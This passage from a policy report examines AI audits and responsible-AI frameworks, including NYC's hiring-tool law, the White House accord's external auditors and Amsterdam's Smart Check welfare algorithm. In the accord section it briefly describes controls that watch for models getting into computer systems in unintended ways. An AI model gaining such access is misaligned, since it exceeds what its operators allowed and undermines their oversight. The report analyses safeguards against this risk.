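The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it, and they received it badly. At the housing agency, one user wanted to know how the model ultimately affected people but could not find out. Both projects had also lost staff who knew why earlier teams had made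 certain choices. Kim and colleagues conclude that if money is short, the best time for an outside check is at the beginning, when a company is still deciding whether to build anything.

This is a weak test of the method. The researchers applied it themselves, and an experienced interviewer without the grading scheme might have found the same problems. They collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they barely tested the half of the method that grades outcomes. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one participant doubted that such people would understand the questions. The project's funders included NIST and the accounting firm PwC, which could gain if companies start buying assurance.

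Six experts in auditing and governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the method. Most thought it was sound and easy to learn, though one found it too general and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose models. A lawyer at a car company argued that internal teams know the business and the system better, and so could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to an outside check. If that view is typical, few companies will volunteer for these checks, and someone will have to require them.

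### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside checks of some hiring tools since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to make organisations commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless it has been audited for bias and they have given the required notices. The auditor must be independent. The employer must repeat the audit every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool. Employers that do not comply can face civil penalties.

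The audit looks for *disparate impact*, meaning that a tool selects some groups less often than others. The usual measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the pass rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. This ratio is easy to calculate and compare between employers, but it cannot show whether the rejected women could have done the job or which part of the process put them at a disadvantage. The law also requires an audit for the tool to be used, but a poor result does not prevent its use.

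*Null Compliance* stresses that the audits cover only race and gender. A video interview tool that marks down people with a speech impediment, or everyone over 55, could have a ratio of 1.0 for every group the auditor examines.

A larger gap is that employers decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city defines this to mean that the tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a factor that overrides other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two firms buy the same ranking software. One automatically interviews the top 20 candidates, and the other tells its recruiters to give more weight to experience than to the score. Only the first needs an audit, even if the second firm's recruiters in practice never look past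 the top 20.

An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is breaking the law. This also makes it hard to calculate what share of employers comply.

The best evidence about compliance with Local Law 144 comes from an audit by the New York State Comptroller. The audit examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the city had missed. The city had found one. One company can account for several instances, so these figures do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke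 the law. They are better evidence of how well the city enforced the law than of how employers in general complied with it.

The comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints among the reasons. According to the comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants therefore often don't know that a tool has screened them and so don't complain about it, which probably made the employers who ignored the law most completely the hardest to catch.

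The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. The department has since become tougher in general, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. Tougher enforcement should help with employers who post nothing, but it cannot make the law apply to exempt tools.

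The comptroller's audit was a fairly successful outside check. The state paid for it, the department could not choose a friendlier auditor, and the public could read the results.

### What makes an outside assessment useful

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, also treats New York's law as a cautionary example, judging that the city drew it too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much. CDT published the article in September in response to a wave of American proposals. These include requiring audits of particular uses, licensing private bodies to certify models, creating a single testing organisation, having a government body approve systems before release, and placing outsiders inside AI companies.

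CDT warns of three ways a badly designed system of outside assessment could fail, and each implies a condition that a good system would have to meet.

- *It examines the most important causes of risk.* A test of a model's answers would have revealed little about the human decisions that contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.
- *It covers the harms that affect people most.* An auditor who looks only for help with biological weapons will not notice that a benefits system cuts off the wrong families.
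- *It protects people more than it protects AI companies.* A certificate could do the reverse if a company can wave it at a court or a worried customer after an assessment that hardly tested anything.

Miranda Bogen, one of the article's three authors and a former responsible AI lead at Meta, has since pressed for audits that can change what a company does. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports her view that outside testing alone will not make the most advanced models safe. The power to change a company's behavior is a further condition, and perhaps the hardest to meet, because someone has to be able to delay a launch when the auditor finds a fault.

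### The auditors under the White House accord

The largest current experiment with hired auditors began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, a company sets up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks this too. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

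The accord had no dates until SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) gives the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
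| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their task is also a little unclear. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls work, but according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies are to hire them "to monitor model safety". A yearly inspection of the controls would satisfy the first description, while the second suggests continuous work with the models.

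The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could comment on the drafts in January, which might improve them. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it later reviews.

Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with checks of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the gaps are real. The article's remedies are mostly ordinary practice in financial auditing. Assessors would disclose their business ties before starting, use defined criteria,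 state what they left out, and have someone independent review the quality of their work.

The accord addresses CDT's concerns about the causes of risk best, because it covers training and a company's own controls as well as the finished model. It addresses the range of harms much less well, since nothing in the four layers concerns discrimination, invented facts about real people or wrongly stopped payments. An auditor could therefore do an excellent job without looking at the kinds of harm that the Dutch families suffered.

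The accord also gives the public little protection if an audit goes badly. The company picks and pays the auditor, and the reports go to a committee of its own board. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that wants outsiders to take its audit seriously could at least publish the auditor's name, the contract's scope and the main findings without revealing how its models work.

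## Do the frameworks reduce harm?

A framework reduces harm only if people use it, find harms they would otherwise have missed, and change the product in a way that prevents injury or loss. Suppose 100 teams are about to release products with serious faults. If 80 teams use a framework properly, 40 of them notice the fault, 20 of those get the product changed, and 10 of the changes work, the framework prevents harm in ten cases. A framework can therefore make little difference even if most teams use it.

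There is plenty of evidence about the use of these frameworks, some experimental evidence on whether they help people find harms, very little on whether they lead to changes in products, and almost none on whether they reduce harm to people.

### Are they used?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Most of these studies relied on what people said about their work: 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops. In three, researchers observed and questioned people while they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is a better guide to what practitioners report than to what they do.

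Practitioners report using these tools much more than they used to. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative, and many had never heard of the free software toolkits for measuring it. From 2023, practitioners more often described regular tests, jobs devoted to responsible AI, and checklists they had adapted to their own projects. Some companies have built the NIST framework into their processes.

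Researchers may have spoken to different people in later years. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought that AI ethics had become a more important issue. All nine reviewers have published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft, which makes some of the tools. But they report so much bad news that these ties probably did not distort the results much.

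More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, lacked expertise or training. In one, people applied all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another, people tried to remove bias by deleting the data on sex, although a model can often infer sex from other details.

More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development, so the people doing it were short of time, money and colleagues. Start-ups had the most trouble. More than 100 studies found the tools too general for daily work. For instance, toolkits mostly test a model's output and give little help with choosing the data. Only 19 of the 161 studies made proposals for a particular product, industry or stage of development.

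The studies disagree about how to get more support from managers. Some recommend arguing that responsible AI is profitable in the long run because it protects a company's reputation and reduces its legal risks. Others warn that companies persuaded this way act only when it suits their business, or adopt tools mainly for publicity. Both could be right, since managers persuaded by the profit argument may fund bias tests but then refuse to act on a result that would delay a launch.

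Survey results also differ on how highly practitioners rank fairness and transparency. Privacy came first in all four surveys that compared priorities, but fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two of them and below concerns such as safety and reliability in the other two. In one survey, practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public cared more about safety and privacy. If the two groups worry about different harms, a framework that only practitioners fill in may miss some that matter to the public.

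Wider use of the frameworks may not even be a good sign. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts committees, forms and reviews that satisfy a regulator but leave its decisions unchanged. They cite Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, which found that personnel departments could build up procedures without much reform. Courts can then treat the procedures as evidence of care. A completed assessment for every product is therefore not enough to show that a company is careful.

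### Do people find more harms?

People can find more harms with the right tool, at least during a trial. The Farsight experiment found this for volunteers at one technology company, but trials with volunteers tend to overstate a tool's benefit. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 engineers care about responsible AI, and each finds three more harms with a new tool, while the other 80 never open it. Together the engineers find 60 more harms, an average of 0.6 each. If only those 20 volunteer for the trial, the researchers will measure a gain of three per engineer, five times the company-wide average.

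Nahar and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their trial of "sticky stories", which are vivid accounts of how a user's own product could hurt someone. Their advertisements mentioned evaluating machine learning models but not responsible AI. They received 291 replies and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Of the 29 people whose results they analysed, they later classed five as "champions", who already promoted responsible AI at work. Of the other 24, two dismissed it, six approved of it but did little, seven followed company rules, and nine knew little about it.

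People answered questions from a Microsoft assessment form in two tasks, the first without stories and the second with either plain or sticky ones. One task concerned resources and opportunities, and the other stereotyping and demeaning output. The average number of harms people listed rose from 1.31 to 2.31 with sticky stories and fell from 1.46 to 1.31 with plain ones. Of the six people who listed no harms in the first task, all five who then read sticky stories listed some in the second, and the one who read plain stories still listed none.

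Champions did about equally well with either kind of story. Five people are too few to prove anything, but the result suggests that a trial on enthusiasts could also underrate a tool meant mainly to get reluctant people started.

This is good evidence that reluctant practitioners can find more harms when they use a suitable tool, but weaker evidence that they would do so at work. The participants received $35 each and spent about an hour thinking aloud in front of a researcher, so they could hardly ignore the form the way the data scientists in the earlier fieldwork had.

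### Do products change?

Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had done anything as a result, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories reported changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking labels more strictly and rewriting terms and conditions. Of the three who had read plain stories, one had changed nothing and the other two had only vague or future plans. This is encouraging, but people who had acted were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked the respondents' products.

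Most evaluations do not get this far. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications about 27 tools, which they chose to cover many types. They distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Usability* is how easily people can use a tool.
- *Efficacy* is whether it produces the desired result in ideal conditions, such as a laboratory.
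- *Effectiveness* is whether using it causes the desired result in a real setting.

Most of the publications were about usability, and only four directly discussed claims about effectiveness. Evaluators typically watched one person use a tool on an invented task, often with old public data such as the 1994 US census. Some recruited only from their own company, and others recruited computer science students. The search dates from late 2022, so it missed the newer trials, but the sticky stories trial also tested people one at a time.

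A tool can be easy to use because it requires so little of people that nothing changes. Developers often try to fit these tools into existing working habits, but Berman and colleagues point out that those habits may be the problem. Testing people one at a time also doesn't show whether they can act on what they find. An engineer may easily find in a trial that a model treats women unfairly, then fail at work to persuade a manager to delay the launch.

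### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A welfare system that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 is one of the best-documented cases of a framework in use. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

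In Amsterdam, a caseworker decides which welfare applications to send to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records or visit applicants at home, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of their cases. The city wanted an algorithm called Smart Check to take over this screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

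The city took nearly every precaution that frameworks recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

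Criticism from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, but the city continued it. The council argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

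Amsterdam then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results under four definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
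| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment can satisfy all four definitions if one group really makes more errors. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 100 applications in group A and 50 in group B need investigation. A model finds 80% of these in each group and wrongly flags 50 people in each, so it is fair by Amsterdam's measure. But someone in group B could reasonably call it unfair, because 56% of the 90 people it flags in that group did nothing wrong, compared with 38% of the 130 it flags in group A.

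In tests on past applications, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The city nearly eliminated this gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. For example, among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. In internal tests, the revised model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the change made the model less fair to full-time parents, and the city had not checked for bias against them.

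Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot with real consequences. The Dutch government's algorithm register had announced the pilot for April to July 2023, but it ran from June to August. The results were poor:

- The city investigated more people than before, not fewer.
- The model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.
- Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.
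- Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off score that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have fixed this problem, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

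In late November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The people running it had wanted about one more year to improve the model.

### Did the framework fail or succeed?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the framework failed. He told the reporters that the city had used every responsible AI tool and still continued with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Some facts support this view. The people Smart Check would assess had asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot, while the experts approved it. The tests before launch were falsely reassuring, and real applicants then faced needless investigations. Amsterdam's elected council learned of the project only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

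On the opposite reading, the framework succeeded because the city found an unfair system and stopped it early. Officials had decided to judge the pilot by whether it was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers. It failed both tests, and they ended it despite years of work. Rotterdam, by contrast, never tested its welfare algorithm for this kind of bias, and suspended it only after journalists had investigated.

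The right reading depends on what the city would have done otherwise. Compared with launching an untested system, the framework probably prevented a lot of harm. Compared with listening to the Participation Council in 2022, it led to a needless pilot and wasted money. The second comparison is more worrying for anyone designing a framework, because the council identified the danger but had no power to stop the project. The project stopped because measurements during real use showed bad results and an official was willing to act on them.

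Stopping Smart Check did not make welfare screening fair, either. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whom it had tested while building the model and found to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

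Even this well-documented case does not show whether fewer people were hurt. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. But Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the differences did not change the overall findings.

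### How could anyone measure an effect on harm?

No published trial appears to have compared the number of people harmed with and without a framework. The evidence on New York City's hiring law, for example, concerns whether employers comply, not whether fewer applicants are unfairly rejected.

A good trial could start with 200 benefits offices that plan to buy similar screening software. Researchers would randomly choose 100 of them to follow a framework that includes consultation, a bias test and a limit on wrongful decisions above which the office must stop using the software. The others would follow their usual procedure. A year later, independent caseworkers would re-examine a random sample of decisions from every office, without knowing which offices had followed the framework, and count the payments that were wrongly stopped.

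Choosing the offices at random matters because careful offices are more likely to adopt a framework voluntarily, and they would probably make fewer mistakes even without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about organisations that choose to adopt AI. It also recommends writing down beforehand how the expected effect would come about, and not introducing other changes at the same time. If the 100 offices also got extra staff, nobody could tell whether the staff or the framework had helped.

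The researchers should count offices that decide not to use the software, because this may be the framework's most valuable result. They should measure waiting times and how many eligible people go unpaid, because an office could avoid wrongful stops by hardly checking anything. They should also record whether each office completed the steps, what it found and what it changed. If the number of wrongful stops didn't fall, these records would show where the process failed.

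Such a trial would take a lot of work. If offices wrongly stop 1% of payments, researchers would need to check about 35,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8%. In practice they would need more, because decisions from the same office tend to be alike. At an hour per decision, checking 70,000 would take one person about 40 years.

Berman and colleagues describe other obstacles. Researchers have not agreed on which outcomes to measure or what a suitable comparison group would be. They struggle to get access to companies, and the tools and the products often change during a study. A company also has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its own assessments don't work. The effects of laws are also hard to test, because when a duty applies to everyone, there is no group without it to compare against.

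Some laws apply to only part of a sector, which allows a cheaper comparison. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment will be compulsory from December 2027 for a public university that ranks job applicants with AI, but not for a car maker that does the same. Researchers could compare how their error rates change, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the group with the duty) − (change in the group without it)

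Suppose universities wrongly reject 50 of every 1,000 applicants before the rule and 35 after it, while car makers go from 50 to 45. The estimated effect is −15 − (−5) = −10, or ten fewer wrongful rejections per 1,000. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is doubtful for such different employers. Deng and colleagues also found that organisations often start preparing before a rule takes effect. If universities improve early, the figures from just before December 2027 will already include part of the benefit, and the estimate will understate the rule's effect.

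Researchers would therefore need to start recording errors well before the deadline, including the errors people make without AI. Amsterdam did this for its caseworkers, so a public body can do it, but few organisations check their existing process before they replace it.
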